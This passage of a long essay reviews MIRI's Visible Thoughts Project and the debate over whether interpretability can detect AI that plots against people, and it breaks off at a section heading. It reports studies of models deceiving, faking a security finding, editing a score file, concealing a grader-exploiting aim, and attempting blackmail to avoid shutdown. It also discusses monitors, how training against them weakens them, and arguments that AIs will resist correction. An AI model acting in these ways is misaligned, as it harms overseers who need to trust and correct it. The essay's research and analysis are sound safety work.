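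Soares also worried that the data might make AI more capable. A model trained on it might keep its plots coherent for longer and remember the facts of its invented world, and the method might generalise to other tasks. MIRI's policy was to try such projects in private first, and to go ahead only if the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely gain in capability. It made a private attempt in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. By November others were publishing related results, and Soares expected only modest gains from the stories, so MIRI made the project public.

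He was right that written thoughts could make models more capable. In January 2022, researchers at Google reported that sufficiently large language models did better on some reasoning tasks when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. They did not need 30 million words of annotated fiction, because they prompted models that already existed.

### What MIRI received

In December 2021 MIRI published answers to common questions about the project and now also offered $20 a step for partial runs, for at least the first 5,000 steps. By 19 January 2022 it had received the first partial run that met its standard. The run was 266 steps long, about a quarter of a full run and one four-hundredth of the 110 runs MIRI wanted. It earned its authors $5,320, and they were still extending it. MIRI recommended it to other writers as a model in that month's newsletter.

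MIRI was still optimistic enough in 2022 to enlarge the Visible Thoughts Project. In its tax return for that year, which Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces, MIRI reported that it had "expanded" the project and started a machine-learning team to work on an agenda that Soares sponsored. At least one group of hobbyists wrote a run as a thread on a collaborative fiction website. One of them was glad to have contributed to an alignment project and asked a year later how it was going.

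In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set the price of every new run at $10 a step. It kept the old rate for runs it had approved for full production before January 2023. MIRI gave no reason for the change. It may have already committed to ten runs at the higher price, or it may have decided that the runs were not worth that much. New authors would now get the 3.3 cents a word that one reader had called too low.

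MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the end of the project. MIRI had hoped to build a new type of dataset, and to use the bounty to attract someone who could build an organisation to produce it. "Neither hope played out," the newsletter reported, and machine learning had moved on, so data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful if it arrived more than two years later.

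MIRI said at the start that it planned to report prize awards publicly. In its closing notice, it thanked "many writers" but gave no totals for runs, steps or dollars, and no total seems to have been published elsewhere. The audited accounts have no separate line for the project. MIRI spent $932,271 on research contractors in 2023, which may include payments to writers, but the accounts don't show how much. The project almost certainly produced more than 266 steps, since several runs were in production in early 2023, but it fell short of the dataset MIRI wanted.

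The project failed at the first stage, before MIRI had the data for its planned experiment, so the failure is poor evidence against readable thoughts. It is better evidence for what Soares had said about MIRI's limited capacity to carry out projects, since his method for finding new leaders depended on a leader turning up.

### Models that reason in text before they answer

By the end of 2024, several companies had released language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1-preview hid part of this text from users, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, let users read its model's reasoning. Three years after MIRI's announcement, a reader returned to it to say that language models with visible thoughts now existed, and congratulated Soares on foreseeing a gain in capability. The reader doubted, though, that anyone had trained them on annotated stories.

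Reasoning models resemble the model MIRI planned, since they write their thoughts first and their answers depend on those thoughts. But MIRI wanted its model to learn by imitating thoughts that people had written, while companies train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers and let the models find whatever reasoning leads to them.

Imitation would have made the thoughts readable, but the model might not have used them. Rewarding correct answers encourages the model to use its thoughts, but doesn't require that a person can follow them or that they mention everything that affected the answer. Suppose a reasoning model has to fix a faulty program and finds that it could delete the failing test instead. It may write this down, in which case a reader can catch it, or it may write three paragraphs about something else and then delete the test.

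OpenAI has released a set of tests for what it calls monitorability, which is roughly how much a monitor, usually another AI model, can find out about a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. OpenAI scores monitorability with g-mean², which in statistics is the product of two proportions.

$$g^2 = (\text{share of bad cases flagged}) \times (\text{share of harmless cases passed})$$

A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but passes no harmless ones, so it scores zero. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and passes 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72. Multiplying the two rates is useful because a company can't improve the score just by making its monitor flag more cases or fewer.

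OpenAI wants to use the tests to track monitorability over time and see how new training methods affect it. It describes the field as still exploring whether reading a model's reasoning "can remain a reliable safety layer". That is cautious wording from a company that sells reasoning models, and it suggests that even if the method works now, a change in training could make it unreliable. OpenAI also left out some tests that use private or restricted data, so outsiders can't repeat the whole set.

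A written plan to cheat is a good reason to investigate a model. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, and weaker still if its makers trained it against the monitor. MIRI's test of changing the thoughts and seeing whether the output changes is still a good one. For a reasoning model, as for the story of the missing map, it can show that the written thoughts affect the output, but not that they are the only thoughts behind it.

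### MIRI's spending after 2022

The closure of the Visible Thoughts Project was part of a larger change in MIRI's priorities. In the same month, MIRI explained that it now put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research. Technical governance means research on questions regulators would need to answer, such as how one country could verify that another is keeping an agreement about AI. The accounts for 2022 and 2023 and MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report* for 2025, which also covers 2024, clearly show the effect.

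| Year | Research | Outreach | Grants to others | All spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3.58m | $0.19m | $0.01m | $5.36m |
| 2023 | $5.10m | $0.95m | $0.32m | $7.10m |
| 2024 | $3.25m | $1.76m | $0.12m | $6.48m |
| 2025 | $1.76m | $3.80m | none | $7.66m |

(The research and outreach columns already include the grants, and the last column also includes management and fundraising.)

What MIRI counted as "research" changed over time. In 2022 it covered MIRI's own alignment agendas, the new machine-learning team and the Visible Thoughts Project. In MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, the research programme is technical governance. The return lists publications on what tests of AI systems can and can't show, why regulators should make the assumptions behind those tests explicit, and how to verify international agreements. MIRI's spending on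 alignment research therefore fell faster than the totals in the research column.

MIRI's grants were too small for it to be the one to give interpretability "all possible dollars". It gave other people and organisations less than $450,000 in these four years. Even if all of that had gone to interpretability, which nothing in the accounts suggests, it would have paid for fewer than two researchers for a year at $250,000 each. The endorsement was advice to other funders and cost MIRI almost no money. That was not hypocritical, since MIRI was a small organisation that spent most of its money on its own staff, and Olah's employer was a company with investors.

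Outreach grew twentyfold between 2022 and 2025. MIRI (2024) said it wanted policymakers and the public to understand why there was an urgent need to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and was considering a website, a book and an online reference work. The auditors' figures show that it acted on these plans. Its advertising spending rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025, and its income from book sales and royalties rose from about $6,000 to about $378,000.

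*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* explains that MIRI had not needed to raise money for some time, partly because it had scaled back its ambitions in alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, almost half of it matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

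For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to help others who were warning the public about superintelligence, and to work out in detail how governments could halt its development.

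## Why did Yudkowsky expect the results to come too late, and did they?

When Yudkowsky predicted in September 2021 that Olah would get "far too little done far too late", he imagined people facing an AGI that they could not align. Researchers could show an "interesting visualized pattern" in the attention of layer 47, but everybody would need to know "was the AGI plotting to kill us or not". Attention is how a language model draws on earlier words as it processes each new one. A picture of it can be accurate without showing what the model is trying to achieve.

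Five years later, researchers can answer part of his question for some models. They have found words such as "blackmail" and "fake" inside a model before it wrote anything. They can't yet reliably tell whether a model is planning something or only representing the idea, and they can't rule out plans they failed to see. It is still unclear whether this is too late, because Yudkowsky's deadline was the arrival of an AI that would kill everyone if somebody made it more powerful, and no such system is known to exist.

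### What the prediction assumed

Yudkowsky assumed that AGI would come soon, that people's understanding of neural networks would grow slowly, and that the question about plotting was far harder than the ones researchers were answering.

Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky tied "soon" to a particular year. Soares wrote that he would not be very shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI. That news might not come for ten or twenty years, but it could also come in two. Yudkowsky said that however many years remained before AGI, alignment research would not be adequate by then if it continued at its current rate. He also expected little time to catch up afterwards, since somebody else would build or steal an AGI within three months to two years of the first.

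He did mention one development that might give researchers more time. AI systems had turned out to need much simpler designs than he had expected, and they improved quickly with more computing power. He found this very unpleasant, but it also made it more plausible that AI would stay below superintelligence for a while. He wasn't sure the extra time would help, but it should help interpretability more than most alignment research, because researchers could practise on capable systems before a mistake was fatal.

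Yudkowsky's description of the state of the research was fair for 2021. Olah's team had just moved from image classifiers to language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the team soon found mechanisms for copying text and continuing simple sequences. But most of the individual neurons they looked at, he wrote, responded to an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts.

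The question about plotting is harder partly because an answer is difficult to check. Researchers who think they have found a car detector can test it on photographs with and without cars. They have no real AGI plots on which to test a plot detector, which would have to distinguish an AI that is trying to mislead people from one that is mistaken or writing a thriller about a poisoner.

### Why someone might fund research they expect to fail

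A calculation with invented numbers shows how Soares could want to fund this research and still expect it to fail. Suppose researchers need 20 units of work to be able to tell whether an AI is plotting. They produce 1 unit in the first year, and their output grows by 25% a year. The number of years they need, T, is the solution of

$$\frac{1.25^{T}-1}{0.25} = 20$$

which is about 8. If a donor doubles their output in every year, the left side doubles and T falls to about 5.6. That is a large improvement, but it is still too late if AGI arrives in 5 years.

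| | Years needed for 20 units | Units finished after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year, growing 25% a year | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Twice that output throughout | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 unit a year, growing 75% a year | 5.0 | 20.6 |

The donor's money could still make the difference. If AGI takes six years instead of five, the doubled programme finishes in time and the original one does not. Nobody in 2021 could predict AGI to within a year, so a reasonable person might fund the doubling while thinking the programme would probably fail.

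The difficulty of the problem matters a lot. If it takes 200 units, the researchers need 17.6 years, or 14.6 with twice the output. The donor has then saved three years, but the work still finishes long after the deadline. Yudkowsky wrote "far too little" and "far too late", so he probably had something like this in mind rather than a near miss.

The table also shows that faster growth can matter more than a larger budget. A field that starts at 1 unit a year but grows by 75% a year just meets the five-year deadline, but one with twice the output and the old growth rate misses it. This favours spending on things that help researchers work faster later, such as training and better tools.

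### The value of small problems

A guest in the September chat told Yudkowsky that he underestimated small problems, because people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he valued decades of such work as much as the guest did. He suspected that the guest expected AGI later than he did and thought alignment was easier. He himself expected the field to end up with "a whole bunch of papers" about small problems that had never led to anything bigger.

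The guest and Yudkowsky agreed that the units add up, but disagreed about how many were needed and how many years were left. Yudkowsky identified the disagreement well in his reply, but he gave no figure for either, so the reply couldn't persuade anyone who didn't already share his expectations.

Later events give the guest's view some support. According to Amodei, superposition held up Anthropic's work on language models for a while. Then his colleagues, in parallel with others, found that an existing technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, could partly untangle the mixed-up neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained to rebuild the first network's activity from a large stock of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, have a single recognisable meaning. For example, Anthropic found one that represents music expressing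 discontent. A tool developed for a different purpose had restarted a stalled field, and a constant growth rate of 25% does not allow for that.

### Features, circuits and a planted fault

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most 3% of them. People could not label that many features by hand, so the researchers had an AI system describe them.

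The next step was circuit tracing, in which researchers follow how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The researchers also saw a model choose rhymes in advance when writing poetry. By spring 2025 they had traced only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

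Circuit tracing addresses a different question from Yudkowsky's. It can show how a model reached a particular answer, and the Dallas circuit is much closer to reasoning than a picture of attention is. The rhymes also show that a model can choose a word before writing it, and that researchers can sometimes detect this. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had asked the question themselves. Someone checking whether a model is plotting has no such starting point, and would have to search millions of circuits for one that nobody has described.

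Anthropic also ran a blind audit, which came closer to the real problem. A red team deliberately trained a fault into a model, and several blue teams then tried to find it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It had learned to believe that the automatic graders used in training had biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and advice to drink bottled water. It catered to these biases and hid its reasons. More than one blue team found the fault, and Amodei reported that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

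This answers part of Yudkowsky's question, since the teams discovered a hidden aim, but they knew there was something to find. His question ends with "or not", and a team that finds nothing wrong with an untampered model can't tell whether the model is honest or the search was poor. Some teams also succeeded without relying on interpretability, so the audit is better evidence about investigation as a whole than about reading networks. A liking for chocolate recipes is also a simpler secret than a plan to deceive people over months.

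### Amodei's case that the race can be won

Amodei accepted that there was a race "between interpretability and model intelligence". He thought recent results had put researchers on the verge of cracking interpretability. He wanted something like a brain scan that would very likely find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years.

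Amodei also thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his estimate, the scan would be ready between 2030 and 2035, so even on his most favourable dates it would come more than two years after the AI. His forecasts therefore implied, as Yudkowsky's did, that interpretability would come too late if nothing changed.

His optimism depended on speeding up interpretability research and gaining time for it to catch up. He called on other AI companies and universities to do more of this research, and on governments to require companies to disclose how they test their models. He also supported limits on exports of advanced chips to China. If the limits gave democratic countries a lead of a year or two, they could spend part of it waiting for interpretability. That lead alone would not quite close the gap between his dates, so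 the research also had to speed up. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's best argument was that the race is not "all-or-nothing", because every advance makes it easier to see and diagnose a model's problems. In the invented calculation, 16.4 units would then be worth about twice as much as 8.2, even though neither reaches 20. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, since a company is better off finding half of them than none. It is less clear for an AI that could kill everyone, because missing a single plot might be enough to let it do so. Much of Yudkowsky and Amodei's disagreement about partial success comes from how much each worried about these two kinds of failure.

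### Nanda's case against relying on it

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think that interpretability was a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains why he changed his mind. He wrote it partly in response to Amodei's essay, and set out to refute the claim that interpretability was the only reliable way to detect deception. He later added a correction because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

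Nanda now rejects the natural argument that people must read an AI's thoughts because a clever, deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He agreed that judging an AI by what it says is a weak test, but objected that people who argue this way hold outward behaviour to a stricter standard than interpretability.

Nanda gave several reasons why interpretability falls short even if the AI isn't trying to hide anything. Superposition can spread an important feature across many neurons. The tools make errors and explain only a fraction of what a model does, and researchers may misread what they find. Nobody has a correct description of a network's thoughts to compare the results with, so it is hard to know how much is missing. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he did not expect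 current approaches to achieve that for a superintelligent AI, with or without interpretability.

He was less pessimistic about the powerful AI systems that would come before superintelligence, and for these he wanted a mix of imperfect methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it, and questioning many copies separately to see whether their stories match. Interpretability was worth including because its mistakes would be partly independent of the other methods' mistakes, although it was probably not his first choice.

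Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarised Nanda's more modest hope as picking up "90% of the concepts it is using 90% of the time". How close this comes to 99.9% depends on whether the tools' mistakes are independent. Suppose a plot involves the same concept at three moments, and a tool has a 10% chance of missing it each time. If the misses are independent, the tool will miss the concept all three times in only one case in a thousand, which meets Nanda's standard. But if the tool has no label for the concept, it will miss it every time. Users would have to know which case applied, and they have no complete list of a model's concepts to check.

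Nanda had also become less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders, which he considered overrated. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he found boring but effective. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activity, using examples they have already labelled as, say, harmless or harmful. It doesn't explain how the network works, and researchers can't train one without examples of what it should detect.

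Nanda's team accordingly moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole models and towards work it could test on current models, as he described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025). He pointed to Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, in which simply strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity had worked better than more complicated methods. The team had retreated from the Circuits ambition of understanding networks unit by unit, and to that extent the change supports Yudkowsky's "too little". But finding out whether a model is plotting doesn't require understanding the whole network, so a narrower method might do it sooner, as long as researchers look in the right place.

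Nanda also could not predict what would happen if AI systems did thousands of years' worth of interpretability research in a data centre, which he thought might well happen before superintelligence. In the invented calculation, the growth rate would jump. But the same systems would probably also speed up the development of more powerful AI, so it isn't obvious whether interpretability or AI development would gain more.

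### Reading words a model has not written

Yudkowsky expected AGI to be more like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, than like GPT-3. He thought an AGI would need a good way to become more capable with more computing power, and that GPT-3 had none. He was partly right, since language models now improve by spending more computing power on long written reasoning. But they are still language models, which has helped interpretability researchers because these models have to turn their internal states into words, while a game-playing program has no vocabulary for expressing its own.

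Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used this in July 2026. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each word or part of a word that might come next. The researchers wanted to know which words a middle layer's list was preparing the model to say, perhaps much later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the list would affect the last layer's list at that position and at all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand passages of text to produce a table of numbers, J, which they used as follows.

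$$\text{scores} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here h is the model's list at layer ℓ, and J estimates what that list would become by the last layer. The other three operations are the same ones the model uses to turn its last list into word scores. The highest-scoring words are the reading. The researchers called this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than how it happens to use a word in one passage.

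The words are part of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a test in which the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the reading, although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is the same kind of check as editing a model's written reasoning, but here the researchers edited reasoning the model had not written down.

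When the researchers removed the strongest of these word patterns everywhere, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is encouraging for anyone trying to detect plots, because a new plan to deceive people would normally take several steps of reasoning. Well-practised behaviour is an important exception, though. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named the wrong language when asked but still wrote good Spanish, which it had practised so much that it did not need the word. Gurnee and colleagues warned that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass these patterns in the same way.

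### The blackmail experiment

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where an email assistant discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The top words included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read the shutdown notice. Just before the model began its reply, they included "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

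They also found "fake" and "fictional" early in the text, so the model seemed to have noticed that the story was staged. To test whether this affected its behaviour, they removed the patterns for 28 words and word fragments with similar meanings. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the removal.

| | Ordinary model | "Fake" and similar patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
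| Stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The difference between 13 cases and none is unlikely to be due to chance, although all 13 come from variants of one story. Removing so many patterns may also have disturbed the model's reasoning in other ways. In the other 167 runs, the model did not attempt blackmail, and it generally reasoned that blackmail was wrong regardless of its own situation, rather than that it was being tested. The experiment therefore shows that recognising a test was one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one.

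This is a partial answer to Yudkowsky's question, and probably the best one available in 2026. Judged by behaviour alone, the model would have had a perfect record, and the researchers found a reason to distrust that record by looking inside. But they could not tell from the words what the model would do. "Threatening" and "murder" were on the list for a model that did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 ordinary runs. A person can also consider a crime and reject it. An alarm triggered by those words would have flagged a model that was about to refuse.

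### Readings from models with known faults

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" at the start of each answer. One request, for a program to check credit card numbers, offered no opportunity to cheat. The words appeared prominently in the cheating model and almost never in a normal one.

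Two findings make this less convincing as a way to detect plots. The researchers found no such signal on requests unrelated to coding, so someone who examined the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed it. The words also appeared in an earlier version of the model that had read documents about cheating but had not yet gone through the training in which it learned to cheat. They may therefore reflect what the model had read as well as what it was disposed to do.

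The researchers searched the readings from the blind audit's model for "reward" and "bias". They found both words even when the question was unrelated, such as 17 times 23, and never found them in a normal model. An older version of the technique detected neither. The result is striking because the model was trained to keep its aim secret. But the researchers chose the two words because they already knew that aim, while the blue teams had started without knowing it. The words appeared among ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", so an auditor without a hint might have overlooked them.

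The examples from Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6 are more realistic, because nobody had planted a fault. In one, the model failed to find a security flaw in some code, so it decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. With the lens, researchers found "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false numbers. These cases are the closest yet to catching a model in the middle of a small deception, but they were selected, so they don't show how often the lens would miss one.

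Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness had inspired the work. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues considered such "mind reading" crucial for steering models towards ethical behaviour. They also noted that the word patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activity. Most of the rest seems to be routine processing, but nobody has shown that all of it is.

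In the same collection, Nanda was enthusiastic about the science. He had reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, so the findings do not depend on Anthropic's models. He wanted to use the lens to examine Google's Gemini models and thought it would suggest explanations he might otherwise miss. But he did not expect it to flag everything important, and he expected many false alarms. He would not be surprised if it was no help in a particular investigation, and added that "basically no existing interpretability technique" met the higher standard.

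The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and Anthropic called it "undoubtedly an imperfect method". When the company published this in July 2026, it had between six and eighteen months left to reach its 2027 goal, depending on whether it meant the start or end of that year.

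## If the tools worked, what would still be missing?

Anthropic's goal for 2027 is to reliably tell, by looking inside a model, whether it is plotting against people. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2021 and 2022 that researchers who could do this would still not know how to build a powerful model that wasn't plotting. They also doubted that being able to read a network would let anyone get work from it that people could safely use. Soares expected an AI's good behaviour to break down at about the time it became dangerous, but he also said that understanding an AI's thinking was one of the few ways to have grounds to trust it.

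### A warning is not a repair

Yudkowsky made the argument in two sentences of "AGI Ruin". With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Researchers read the thoughts of an AGI that is still too weak to kill everyone, and learn that it is planning to.
2. The laboratory that built it refuses to run it.
3. Nobody can turn the discovery into a method for building a stronger AGI that has no such plan.
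4. About two years later, a less careful laboratory builds the stronger AGI anyway.

In Yudkowsky's example, DeepMind refuses to continue but Facebook AI Research carries on, so everybody still dies, about two years later than they otherwise would have. Humanity gains only "dying with more dignity".

The conclusion fails if the rivals stop or if somebody finds a fix. In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build AGI first and another group to follow within a year. If that group was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too. But he thought the technology would then reach Facebook, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. He thought even several major governments could not prevent this unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

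One guest asked whether public fear could make all such projects difficult. Another pointed out that a lack of public support had probably delayed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not see the point of a delay if nobody had a solution by the end of it. He also worried that officials would use the fear to justify building a government AGI first. After Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, reminded him that gloom about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, he wrote a slightly less fatalistic preface to the published log. He thought some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that even one more year was worth having.

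Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah argued about repair on 6 November 2021. Yudkowsky had asked for concrete examples of a safe, limited AI helping with alignment, and Shah offered several. An AI assistant could examine a network's units, experiment on them and give each one a name that people understand. It could rewrite the whole network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make another system misbehave, so that the system's makers could train the system on those inputs.

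Yudkowsky said he had thought of similar tools himself. At the usual success rate of 5%, testing 60 of his ideas might produce three that worked. Even so, he expected better transparency to give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, but no way to stop them.

Shah pointed out an obvious gap in the argument: the search for bad inputs does change the system, because its makers train on whatever they find. Later in the conversation, Yudkowsky gave his reason for doubting such corrections. He imagined DeepMind noticing that a system had started to manipulate the people it talked to. The company could train until the manipulation was no longer visible, but its cause would remain. (Training against a detector can also teach a system to evade it.) Shah said that if he believed alignment was as hard as Yudkowsky did, and if laboratories were racing, he would agree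 that people were in trouble. Their disagreement was mostly about how hard it would be to fix the underlying problem.

A perfect detector could be enough without any repair if training sometimes goes right by luck, since a laboratory could throw away each bad model and start again, as Olah proposed. If a share p of all newly trained models is safe, the chance of finding at least one safe model in n attempts is

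$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A laboratory with a two-year lead can train six models if each takes four months. If three in ten such models are safe, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one safe model. The chance falls to 47% if one in ten is safe, and to 6% if one in a hundred is. These shares are hypothetical. Nobody knows the real share, but much of the dispute depends on it. Yudkowsky evidently thought it was close to zero for any system powerful enough to matter. Someone who thinks it is 30% should regard a perfect detector as most of the solution.

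### From readable numbers to a design nobody can check

Another guest in the September chat wanted to limit AI to well-specified jobs and have people approve an action only if they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky agreed that people could safely do plenty with weak AI systems, such as generating pictures of cats. But he thought that no AI whose work people can vet this way is powerful enough to save the world. His example of a powerful enough system was still an AGI that designs molecular machines, and nobody can read a long DNA sequence and tell everything the resulting proteins will do.

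When a guest suggested giving the human checkers AI assistants, Yudkowsky replied that people could look at the numbers and the Python code, but "how do you get from there to trustworthy nanosystem designs?" His reasoning was roughly as follows:

1. To stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI, people need a design that they could not have produced themselves.
2. They cannot tell from the design alone whether it is safe to build.
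3. They must therefore rely on the system that produced it.
4. Understanding some of that system's thoughts is not enough, because the design comes out of a much bigger system than the part they understand.

So inspection of this kind does not give them a design they can trust.

The guest objected that people can often check an explanation or a proof they could never have found. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could argue convincingly for false claims, or manipulate its readers in ways nobody would understand even afterwards. He said that anyone who dared to read its arguments must already believe it was aligned, and asked where that belief came from.

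The guest replied that people could work out how to build the machines "the hard way", as if AI did not exist, and then use AI to speed up only the steps they already knew how to vet. Yudkowsky compared this to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He expected somebody to end the world with stolen code about fifty years before the slow method could produce anything comparable. He also doubted that a fast AI trained to imitate a slow, checked procedure would do so faithfully. But his main objection was the lack of time, so his argument partly depends on the earlier one about rivals. If people could hold off every other AGI project for fifty years, the guest's plan might work.

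Steve Omohundro's case for mathematical proof was also stronger than the dispute over rounding errors suggests. He agreed that the neural networks of the time would be dangerous if scaled up, and he expected researchers to abandon them soon for methods designed with proof in mind, though five years later they have not. Under his "Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy", nobody would deploy a system without a proof that its behaviour stayed within set limits. The limits would at first be tighter than necessary, and people would relax them as they learned more.

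Yudkowsky supposed, for the sake of argument, that an AI's beliefs and goals were written in structured symbols instead of huge lists of numbers. He still saw a gap between what people could prove and what they wanted to be true. A learning algorithm would have produced the symbols without comments explaining them, and the symbols would not exactly match human concepts or the world. A theorem that the AI pursues the goal in its goal file would be reassuring only if the file's contents meant what people thought they meant.

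Omohundro's robot butler has the same problem on a small scale. It can telephone a burglar without violating the theorem, as long as it stays indoors. The engineers can add a rule about telephones, but they cannot prove that their list of rules is complete.

Some researchers at DeepMind rejected the claim that people need an uncheckable design. Eight members of its alignment team reviewed Yudkowsky's arguments in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. In a later summary, written from the perspective of the team's own plan, they expected some trade-off between how powerful a system is and how well people can understand it, but no fundamental obstacle. They thought interpretability was possible, though probably very hard. They also doubted that anyone had to carry out a pivotal act, although they agreed that the period of acute danger had to end somehow. If no pivotal act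 is needed, many modest improvements that people can check might replace a single uncheckable design.

### The sharp left turn

In June 2022 Soares gave a more general reason to expect good behaviour to fail. He predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that could master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats. He called this the "sharp left turn". It wouldn't necessarily involve the AI rewriting its own code, he said, since humans can do many things that chimpanzees can't without being able to rewrite their brains.

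His argument has four steps:

1. Very different kinds of training teach an AI the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so its abilities carry over to new situations.
2. An AI can apply those lessons to almost any goal, and nothing equally strong pulls its goal towards the one its makers want.
3. For almost any goal, an AI that thinks well will see reasons to avoid being switched off or corrected.
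4. The makers have trained it to accept correction only in situations that it met before its abilities spread.

Soares argued that an AI's abilities will generalise but its alignment, by default, will not. He compared this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and it gave them hunger and a sex drive, which worked well enough to that end. Their descendants became intelligent enough to understand what they had been selected for, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

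He also described a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid stripping the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. It has also trained the AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely. That training still works after the left turn, because clear thinking is useful for any goal, but the training to accept removal stops working, and the AI begins to deceive its makers when this helps it survive.

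Soares said he was stating his position without fully arguing for it. He conceded that human designers can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might an AI that passed certain levels of ability without such a turn. But he couldn't say in advance which levels, and he expected little further evidence before it was too late, which he admitted was inconvenient. Language models have become far more capable since 2022, but because he named no level, it is hard to say whether this counts against him.

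Soares's opponents mostly questioned whether the turn would happen. Shah thought it unlikely, so he worked on the situations he did expect. Ngo thought Soares's view was perhaps 20% likely to be right. One reader, summarizing another commenter's objection, wrote that people would have more chance to steer an AI if it began to plan while it was still gaining most of its ability from gradient descent. A different commenter preferred to compare AI training to how a person acquires values while growing up, rather than to evolution, which shaped people's brains and rewards but never trained their goals directly.

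*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposing argument that alignment generalises further than abilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently an AI will work and how closely people will supervise it, and its conclusions are mostly pessimistic. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in a later interview that he knew of no particularly compelling argument that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but that he found it plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

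### What Soares granted

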